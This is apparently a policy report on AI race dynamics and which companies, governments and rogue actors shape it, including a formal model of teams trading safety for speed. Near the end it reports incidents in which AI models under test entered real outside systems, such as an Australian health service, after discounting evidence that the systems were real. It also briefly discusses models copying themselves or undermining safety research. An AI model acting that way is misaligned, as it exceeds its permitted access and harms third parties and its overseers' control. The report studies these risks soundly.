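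I would not put much weight on that extrapolation when filling in the table, because Mozilla campaigns for open software and small errors in either doubling time would change the projected date a lot. All such figures also compare only public models, while the leaders' best systems are private. Anthropic had trained at least one model well beyond Fable 5.2 by November, so the gap between the best model in existence and the best one that anyone can download is probably longer than 93 days.

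A follower can change the race without leading it. It can make the leader feel less safe, as DeepSeek did with R1, or cut the leader's income. Cloutier and colleagues think that open models such as Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. If customers can get nearly the same work for a fraction of the price, the leading companies will have smaller margins to pay for the next generation of chips. This might slow them down, or push them to release stronger models sooner to justify their prices.

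Releasing a model's weights is a decision about safety, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A company that sells access instead can withdraw the model after finding a dangerous flaw.

### Suppliers of chips and data centres

A developer that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing depends on its suppliers, and a handful of them could change which developer leads. If Nvidia or the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC favoured one customer in a chip shortage, that customer could train its next model months before the others. A data-centre operator could set a developer back by delaying a site. Governments also influence developers through these suppliers, for instance with export rules on chips.

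Some suppliers are also competitors. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power, but Google also builds rival models and Amazon now has Ergo. Nvidia publishes open-weight models of its own. Each of these companies needs a single row that records all its roles, because those roles create conflicting incentives. Amazon, for example, may want Ergo to succeed, but it also earns money when Anthropic trains a better model.

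Most small suppliers do not have enough influence over an AI race to be included. A company that builds cooling equipment, for example, has little influence unless no other company can make the same part.

### Investors, employees and evaluators

Investors have more influence over a developer that badly needs their money. Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year is more than its compute bill of about $40 billion, so it could probably keep its present computers running without new funds, although it has other costs too. But You found that the bill has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Another year of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's bill to about $160 billion. A company that wants to keep increasing its compute spending this fast has to persuade investors or lenders long before the revenue arrives, and they could ask for greater safety or faster development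 in return.

Employees can refuse work, leave for a rival or warn the public. Those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* used the mildest of these powers. Employees had the most leverage while skilled researchers were the scarcest input. As AI takes over more of the research, a walkout by fifty engineers disrupts a company less, so employees may keep this leverage for only a few more years.

Outside evaluators affect the race by changing what other people believe about a model, since they usually can't stop a developer themselves. A government might intervene if it trusted an evaluator's report, and a rival might slow down if it learned that the leader was less far ahead than it had feared. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. How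 useful this is will depend on whether the evaluators can publish unfavourable findings.

Evaluators' job is also becoming harder. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, found that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If evaluators can no longer tell two strong models apart, everyone will have to guess how far a developer is from the lead.

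### Whether small research groups still matter

In 2020 a list of possible winners would have been much longer. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 active projects to build AGI in 37 countries, based on a search of academic journals, company databases and websites. About half belonged to private companies. Almost half were in the United States, five were in China, and six operated in both countries. Most did no visible work on safety, and the survey found no sign of a government pursuing AGI for strategic advantage.

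Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 projects in 2020, up from 70 in 2017. Thirteen of the 2017 projects had stopped and 15 new ones had started. Their figure for 2017 is higher than the 45 counted by an earlier survey because they used better search methods. The 2020 count is a lower bound, since their survey relied on public information, mostly in English.

The four largest projects by staff were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two Swiss projects that aimed to simulate the brain. Only DeepMind and OpenAI went on to lead the field, so size in 2020 was only a moderate guide to which projects would matter. The survey selected projects by their goals, but this report selects them by what they could change, and most of the survey's 72 projects would not qualify today.

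Whether any small group could qualify for inclusion depends on what limits progress toward AGI. The Tokyo participants wrote that AGI might take a large, well-funded project with a lot of infrastructure. They also wrote that a few key insights might be enough, and that a small group might have them, as Google's founders did with web search. The participants added that a small group might also build its insight on a bigger group's work. Open-weight models now make it easy to build on such work.

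Anthropic's spending suggests the first possibility. In December 2026, however, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more computing) accounted for most of the recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate, attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms.

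By a rough calculation, that is not much computing. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent about 70 times as much in a single quarter. Some of the difference comes from serving customers, but some comes from the experiments researchers run to find better methods, which is why Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A newcomer with $140 million could pay for the final run but might not know how to design it.

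Many methods also bring large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A small group that tested the design on small models would see a 10% gain and might well drop it.

The two views differ on how many organisations could enter, partly because they concern different questions. Only the present leaders, a few other large companies and perhaps some governments can afford the computing and research needed to take the lead. Far more organisations could reach today's level later, and their number grows every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale to track progress, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient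 each year. At that rate, the $140 million run would cost anyone who had learned the methods about $23 million after one year and $4 million after two.

That affects how safe the result is, even if it never changes who leads. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that Kaplan's figure was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters, since dangerous models might soon need only clusters too small to monitor. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, and that the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Both points can be true, because models as strong as the leaders' best can be built cheaply a year later.

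The figure is also a reason not to select developers by whether their training runs pass a compute threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. Since June it has proposed 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A table based on 10^26 would have missed most of the models Anthropic released this year.

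A sensible table would give each large developer its own row and group the small ones in a single row. That row would cover decisions to publish a major discovery, sell it to one of the leaders, or remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

### Evidence that companies race

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is among the best evidence. The company dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, argues that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down or stop for a while, but that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and anyone who carries on while the others pause may take the lead.

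In terms of the RAND game, Anthropic's policy changed from holding back regardless of what its rivals did to holding back only if they did too. The new policy is a reasonable strategy in a coordination problem. The change is also a clear case of rivalry affecting a safety policy, since the argument for it would make no sense for a company without rivals. It doesn't show that Anthropic has trained a model it would otherwise have delayed. Evidence of that would be a case in which the company went ahead even though its own risk assessment called for a pause.

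On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision and said they had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all want the same remedy. The accusation of racing is consistent with Anthropic's own account. The two sides disagree about whether a careful company does more good by staying at the front or by stopping.

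Other companies' leaders have been more direct about slowing rivals. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage as part of the race narrative.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts in three rounds using the Delphi method, which let participants revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities at the top of the list. They thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities more likely than one from competition, at 21.5%, but the margins of error overlap.

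These ratings are weak evidence that companies are racing. The survey defined the risk as competition in an AI "race" that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so participants were judging how bad such a race would be. They also had no special access to what happens inside the companies.

### When competition rewards safety

Customers punish some failures by switching products, as when a coding assistant deletes a company's files. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes such product accidents from those that harm third parties. Market forces add to the legal incentive to prevent product accidents, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm third parties. A developer also can't pay more than it owns, however large the damage.

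Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, adds that the race for market share distorts what developers spend on research. Safety research has high fixed costs and its results also benefit rivals, so each company has a reason to let another pay for it. But a serious accident at one developer would damage the whole industry's reputation, so they all have an interest in preventing it. Trout proposes a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer they jointly own.

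Work on safety can also help a company win customers. The 虎嗅 commentary, which is hostile to Anthropic's chief executive, warns Chinese developers that neglecting interpretability and safety hurts them, because banks, hospitals and infrastructure operators are reluctant to use AI that nobody can explain. This is plausible, but Anthropic's success with businesses is poor evidence for it, since the same commentary credits that success mainly to the company's focus on coding and business customers.

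The exchange of loss curves is a better example. When Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo publicly thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Within two weeks, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and wrote that he was responding in kind. Both companies gave away information that helps their competitors, and at least one did so because a rival had gone first.

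## Which governments and rogue actors to include

The analysis should include a government, like a company, if it could make a decision that would change the race. But "the United States" and "China" are too broad to be single entries, because the parts of a government make different decisions and often have different goals.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a new rule on AI chips. In a press release, its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule (BIS, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions but later played them down, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An analysis that treats Washington as a single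 actor would miss these differences and the chance that replacing one official could change the policy.

China should also be treated as several actors. After a 2018 strategy meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues warned in *Artificial General Intelligence* that Americans tended to picture China as one closed entity with a single AI drive, although its agencies had many different agendas.

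A head of government usually wants quick results and the freedom to change course. A military wants systems its rival lacks, but it also needs them to work in battle, so it has reason to test them. Regulators get blamed for accidents and get little credit for speed. Legislators answer to voters who may never think about AGI.

A government office probably needs its own row if it can make a decision the rest of the government can't quickly reverse. The US Congress qualifies because a president can relax a department's rule far more easily than a law. In early December Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, The Washington Sun reported.

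### The roles a state can play

| Role | A decision that would matter | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Paying for a data centre that investors think too risky | The developer that gets it speeds up |
| Customer | Buying only models that have passed a safety test | Care becomes profitable |
| Regulator | Requiring outside tests before release | Developers at home slow down, but foreign ones may not |
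| Owner of a national project | Merging several developers into one | The race at home ends, and rivals abroad may take fright |
| Saboteur | Damaging a rival's data centre | The rival slows down, and may retaliate |
| Party to an agreement | Accepting limits if the other side does too | Both slow down, if each can check on the other |

One state can play several of these roles at once. When the United States restricts chip exports, it regulates its own companies to slow a rival. An army that buys AI may press for early delivery while a regulator in the same country asks for longer tests.

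The government's role as owner is still mostly a proposal. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites this as evidence that influential people in Washington want a race.

### The American position

The best AI chip that Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia is the H200, its second-tier model, and they need a US licence to get it. They could avoid this limit by renting better chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, aims to stop that. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main changes:

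- Advanced chips need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- They also need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have an American parent.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls if the US government has not approved its designer.

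The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. This delay could add about six months to Moonshot's lag before each release.

President Trump's public statements on AI have varied. In September 2026 he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they do not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

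Most of these remarks are consistent with the view that the president will accept precautions if they only slightly reduce the United States' lead. That would also explain why the administration has preferred voluntary commitments, such as September's White House Accord, to binding rules. The chip rule is stronger evidence than any of the statements because it reduces American companies' sales.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

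China's government has also started to speak of serious danger. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

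The essay shows that some people near the top of the party take very powerful AI seriously, but it is poor evidence of how fast they want to develop it. An official who believes in an intelligence explosion might want to slow everyone down, or might want China to build such AI first.

The claim that China is mainly trying to adopt AI across its economy rests on other evidence. In a 2025 paper on race talk that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither public rhetoric nor visible investment supports the view that China is pursuing an AGI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone was in such a race in mid-2025, because governments were putting relatively little money into frontier systems and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. Many frontier models were also open-weight, and states in a real race would probably have stopped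 giving them away.

These are good signs to watch, but they fit a race between states better than one between companies. A company can race using private money, and it may publish its model's weights to win customers from a rival.

China's chip purchases look more like part of a long campaign for self-sufficiency than a sprint to AGI. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s as the country tried to build up its own chip industry, which was probably many years behind. A government sprinting to AGI would presumably want every good chip it could get. But Bessent was defending American policy at the time, and Chinese developers had less need to buy chips while they could rent better ones.

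Some Chinese companies are probably racing, while the Chinese state seems to be mainly pursuing AI adoption and independence from foreign suppliers. DeepSeek's quick answer to OpenAI's o1 supports the claim about companies. The claim about the state is less certain because a secret programme would leave little public trace. Beijing might be changing course if it concentrated money and chips in one or two frontier projects, restricted its researchers' travel, or told its companies to stop releasing model weights.

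### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September 2026. The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to similar accounts from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

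The U.S. and Chinese accounts of the talks differ slightly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. China's Foreign Ministry still called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If a future agreement covers "super intelligence", the parties will need to settle whether the term means every chatbot or only systems far more capable than human experts.

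Bessent wants the channel to let each government promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as serious or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, argued that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

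Suppose an American model under test gets into a Chinese hospital's computers. The developer may notice first, but it has to tell a US official, who has to decide whether to warn the Chinese government. By then the Chinese military may have found the intrusion and traced it to the United States. Chinese officials are more likely to believe it was an accident if the warning arrives within an hour than if it arrives a week later, after they have complained.

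Something similar has already happened to a third country, Australia, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped it. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model reached records about individual patients.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also gave a narrower version, that no "major" military operation should start without a human. A drone strike on one vehicle without human involvement might break the first promise but not the second. Later that month, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that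 neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The talks are therefore weak evidence of restraint, but they show that competition has not prevented contact. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The US Treasury and the Chinese Commerce Ministry have led the work. This matters for an actor table because neither controls its country's weapons or trains frontier models, so a warning would still have to reach the people who do.

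### What middle powers and chip-making states can do

Few countries could lead a race, but several supply things that the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could delay a frontier developer by restricting exports, but its companies would lose sales and it might lose American protection.

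The November rule makes factories partly responsible for enforcing the controls. A factory outside the United States has to satisfy American officials about who designed a chip before treating the chip as unrestricted. Its home government can help with the checks, ignore them or object.

Countries that host data centres have a different kind of influence, which depends on their acting together. If only Malaysia refused to let Chinese developers rent chips, the developers could move their work to Indonesia, but they would struggle to find an alternative if all the likely hosts refused. The American licence requirement for five countries works on this principle, but it also favours American-owned buyers over local ones, which gives the hosts some reason to resent it.

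Middle powers can also supply information. Britain's government has its own testers for frontier models, and other countries could fund similar teams. A joint finding by several of these teams might be credible in both Washington and Beijing, where officials are likely to distrust anything from the other capital. Large markets such as the European Union can make safety tests a condition of sale, though this does little about a system that a developer keeps for its own research.

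### Whether racing serves a state's own interest

A government might race even if it didn't care about the rest of the world, so the debate over racing is largely about self-interest. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps makes an unusual case for speed on these grounds. She argues that hurrying through the ambiguous years before AGI would leave less room for misjudgement.

Kreps expects AGI to help, because a good system could simulate a crisis and show leaders how the other side might see a blockade or sanctions. Governments and companies would run their own simulations but share some assumptions and formats, so that even rivals with different aims would start to make similar forecasts.

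As Kreps states, the case depends on key governments being able to see roughly how far others have got, for example from test results or the size of their computing clusters. Kreps also concedes that transparency is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens up while its rival stays closed may lose out.

Speed and openness conflict here, because a state in a hurry has more to hide. Each month of a fast race may therefore be more dangerous than a month of a slow one. If the risk of war is 1% a month, the total risk over 24 months is about 21%. Halving the period at the same monthly risk would cut the total to about 11%. But if secrecy raised the monthly risk to 2.5%, the total over 12 months would be about 26%. The faster race is more dangerous overall if its monthly risk exceeds about 2%.

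Kreps's historical example also fits poorly, because the crises it cites over Berlin, Korea and Cuba all came after 1945, when the atomic bomb already existed. Building the bomb did not end the uncertainty, because each side then had to guess how many weapons the other had and when it would use them. AGI might start a similar period. Kreps also estimates that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is only two years away, speeding up would shorten the uncertainty by much less.

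Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant many of the racers' assumptions but still argue that racing is a mistake. They object that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they claim, and that there are better alternatives.

They list five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls AGI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Better alignment would directly address only the first. The others need laws, treaties or changes in institutions, which take time, and a race leaves less time for them.

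Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs powerful systems to study, so slower progress would also slow safety work. They are partly right, but if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Twice as many people or AI systems could make up for the lost time if the work can be divided among them, but a legislature can't pass a law twice as fast by doubling its members. This objection to racing is therefore strongest for dangers that need a political response, and Kreps's case, which concerns misjudgement between states, does not address most of them.

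The first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate its rivals if they are only slightly behind. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, it might need a system fifteen levels ahead rather than one. Rivals could steal its model or attack its data centres before it got that far. A very fast intelligence explosion could produce a large enough lead, but it would also raise the chance that nobody controls the resulting system.

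This is plausible, though a stolen model is less useful to a country that lacks the chips to run it. Doubt about the prize also weakens part of the argument about danger, since a preventive war makes sense only to a government that thinks AGI would give the winner control. For Kreps, a smaller prize means less reason to fear the uncertain years before AGI, and so less reason to rush through them.

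Cooperation could mean agreed safety tests, shared research on preventing misuse, or a joint decision not to build AGI yet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence, in which states threaten to disrupt each other's most dangerous projects, but they are unsure whether it would be wise. They cite Cold War cooperation between enemies as proof that cooperation is possible, but leave aside how likely it is. The 2026 dialogue gives their view modest support. Kreps's own tools, such as tracking computing power and auditing hardware, would work at least as well in a slow race as in a fast one, so they are a reason to be open but not to go faster.

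Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize each objection's effect as payoffs to one of two identical countries. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the danger | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

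In the first two rows the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, so the danger alone does not change anyone's choice. In the third row a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. Racing is never the worse choice there, so a cautious government might still race in case its rival does. Only the last row gives a country a reason to hold back, but it is still a coordination problem. With that row's numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too.

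The argument therefore depends mostly on cooperation, for which there is the least evidence. Another argument leads to the same conclusion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be far worse than a rival's victory. If a government believed that two racers were likely to destroy themselves, it would rank "both race" below "hold back alone". In the third row, holding back would then never be the worse choice, with or without an agreement.

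The main question is whether a government would rather let a rival win than race. Most officials in Washington and Beijing probably would not, at least while they think the chance of disaster is small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, but they think such certainty is unrealistic because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

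### Rogue actors and how they might get powerful AI

A rogue actor is one that obtains or builds powerful AI outside the rules that bind the others. The term depends on there being rules, so a secret military project is just another competitor until there is a treaty. Sorting rogue actors by how they would get the technology is more useful than sorting them by who they are, because each route calls for a different defence.

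| Route | What the actor gets | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from outside | A copy of a frontier model | Chips to run it and people to improve it |
| A dishonest insider | Secrets, methods or a model | A buyer or sponsor with the means to use them |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | A model some months behind the best | The leaders' newest abilities |
| A secret project | A system of its own | Freedom to hire, buy chips and use electricity openly |
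| A faction inside a developer | The best model, with the computers to run it | Secrecy from colleagues |

Security specialists worry most about states stealing AI models. On one scale of computer security from 1 to 5, a company at level 5 could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that most estimates put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and that reaching the top levels would take more than a few months of quick fixes. A criminal gang might use a stolen model for fraud, but a state with its own data centres could use it to catch up in the main race.

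A 2026 intrusion at Anthropic shows how exposed the companies are. In October, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it did not reach model weights, source code or conversations and that Cathedral had overstated the risk. eSecurity Planet reported both accounts.

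The other case is still only an accusation. According to TechSpot, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October and accused the engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. A conviction would show only that an insider can get close to a company's plans, not that one can take a model.

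Rogue actors can get open-weight models without stealing them, and can remove the safeguards without the developer's knowledge. Bessent has said that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks. He is an official talking about a rival's products, so an analyst should ask which models and attacks he means before relying on the claim. Even if the claim is wrong, the general risk remains, because attackers can use the same models that help defenders find security flaws.

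Secret AI projects get easier as algorithms improve, but overtaking the frontier would probably still take a large computing cluster, which uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. A hidden group is therefore more likely to reach last year's frontier than to take the lead, though last year's capabilities could be enough for a weapon.

A faction inside a developer is the easiest rogue actor to overlook, because it already has everything it needs. It might be a few engineers, the chief executive and a few allies, or officials who have taken control of a national project. In the past, anyone who seized power needed many helpers, and some of them refused. If AI systems do the work, fewer people can refuse. Such a faction could appear even in a company with excellent security against outsiders. It would have more to seize if a government merged all its developers into one project. The defences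 are internal: shared control over the most capable models, records that nobody can alter alone, and protection for staff who report abuses.

### Whether AI systems count as actors

Several AI models entered real computer systems during tests in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents involving Claude models between 30 July and 9 September, and later analysed the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In these cases, it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The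 Indian Express.

One reason to treat such systems as actors is that they took steps their developers did not want, which can affect the race. After one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. An analysis that includes only people might also leave out a system that copies itself or undermines safety research, the danger that most worries many researchers.

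Anthropic's models were closer to reckless obedience than to rebellion. They were trying to finish tasks that people had set them, and there is no sign that their actions were aimed at slowing a rival or keeping control of anything afterwards. People made the decisions that changed the race, such as the decision to pause. Calling a model an actor could also draw attention away from whoever connected it to the internet.

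For now, such incidents fit best in the developer's row, as evidence of how well it controls its systems. An AI system should get its own row if it pursues an aim that nobody gave it, continues after people try to stop it, and has enough money, computing power or access to make a difference. No disclosed case meets all three conditions. A model that copied itself to a rented server and resisted removal would come close, and the analyst would then need to ask what aim it was pursuing and who could stop it, as with any other rogue actor.

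## How to work out when cutting safety pays

A developer that skips a safety test saves time and adds risk. Whether that trade is worth it to the developer depends mostly on how close its rivals are and how much it minds losing to them. The RAND game offers only two choices, holding back or racing. Armstrong and colleagues' model, issued in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016, lets each team choose how much safety to give up.

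### Capability minus safety

The race in the model has four steps.

1. Each of n teams receives a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ (the Greek letter mu). Every value in that range is equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions.
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
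4. That AI works safely with probability s, the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. A team that sees a rival win safely gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity is also the highest chance of disaster a team would accept to win the race itself rather than have its rival win with no risk of disaster. For example, a team with enmity 0.2 would accept a risk of up to 20%.

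The model subtracts safety from capability, so both are on the same scale. A lead of 0.1 means that the leader could set its safety level 0.1 higher than its rival's and still tie. If full precautions would take ten months, a lead of 0.1 is equivalent to one month of precautions. This conversion assumes that every month of precautions adds the same amount of safety, which is probably not true of real testing.

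### When every team knows every capability

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. By going just below it, the follower wins and expects a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

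The leader wants to be as safe as it can without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ/e, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. If Δ/e is more than 1, it chooses s = 1 and the chance of disaster is zero.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If enmity is only 0.2, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. In the second case, the follower chooses a safety of 0.4, which puts it level with the leader in the race. It gains nothing by choosing a lower safety, since losing is already worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to it. But if the follower were more careful, the leader could be more careful too.

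This formula uses the follower's enmity, so a leader with no enmity of its own still has to cut corners if the team behind would take large risks to beat it.

The size of the lead depends on the teams' random capabilities. When µ is 1, the average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is 1/(n + 1), or one third for two teams and one sixth for five. When enmity is 1, the leader's safety equals this gap, so the average chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

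### When teams know less

If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and a win is worth es more to it than a loss, so it gains εes/µ. But its AI is also more dangerous if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en). With µ and e both 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance.

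In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The weaker a team is, the more it cuts corners, but the strongest team still wins. The danger therefore arises when all the teams are weak, rather than when the race is close, as it does with full information.

The chances of disaster below come from the paper's formulas.

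| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 33% |
| Every capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 42% |

More teams make the race more dangerous for two reasons. With full information, the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than a pair would be. With no information, a team is harmed by its own safety cuts only if it wins, and each of five teams expects to win only a fifth of the time. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to cut safety.

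Ignorance is safer because a team that doesn't know where it stands still has a fair chance of winning, and so has something to lose by making its AI dangerous. A team that knows it is behind will lose anyway unless it cuts safety further than the leader. The paper's warning about information needs qualifying, though. Ignorance is never the more dangerous case in the model, but learning about rivals as well as oneself lowers the danger in the table when enmity is 0.5 and raises it when µ is 2.

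In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because the teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves, but developers keep their best systems private. Today's developers are probably between the second and third rows.

The paper's remedies follow from the formulas. Teams can merge or build trust, and funders can favour research approaches where cutting safety saves little time.

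### Which assumptions matter most

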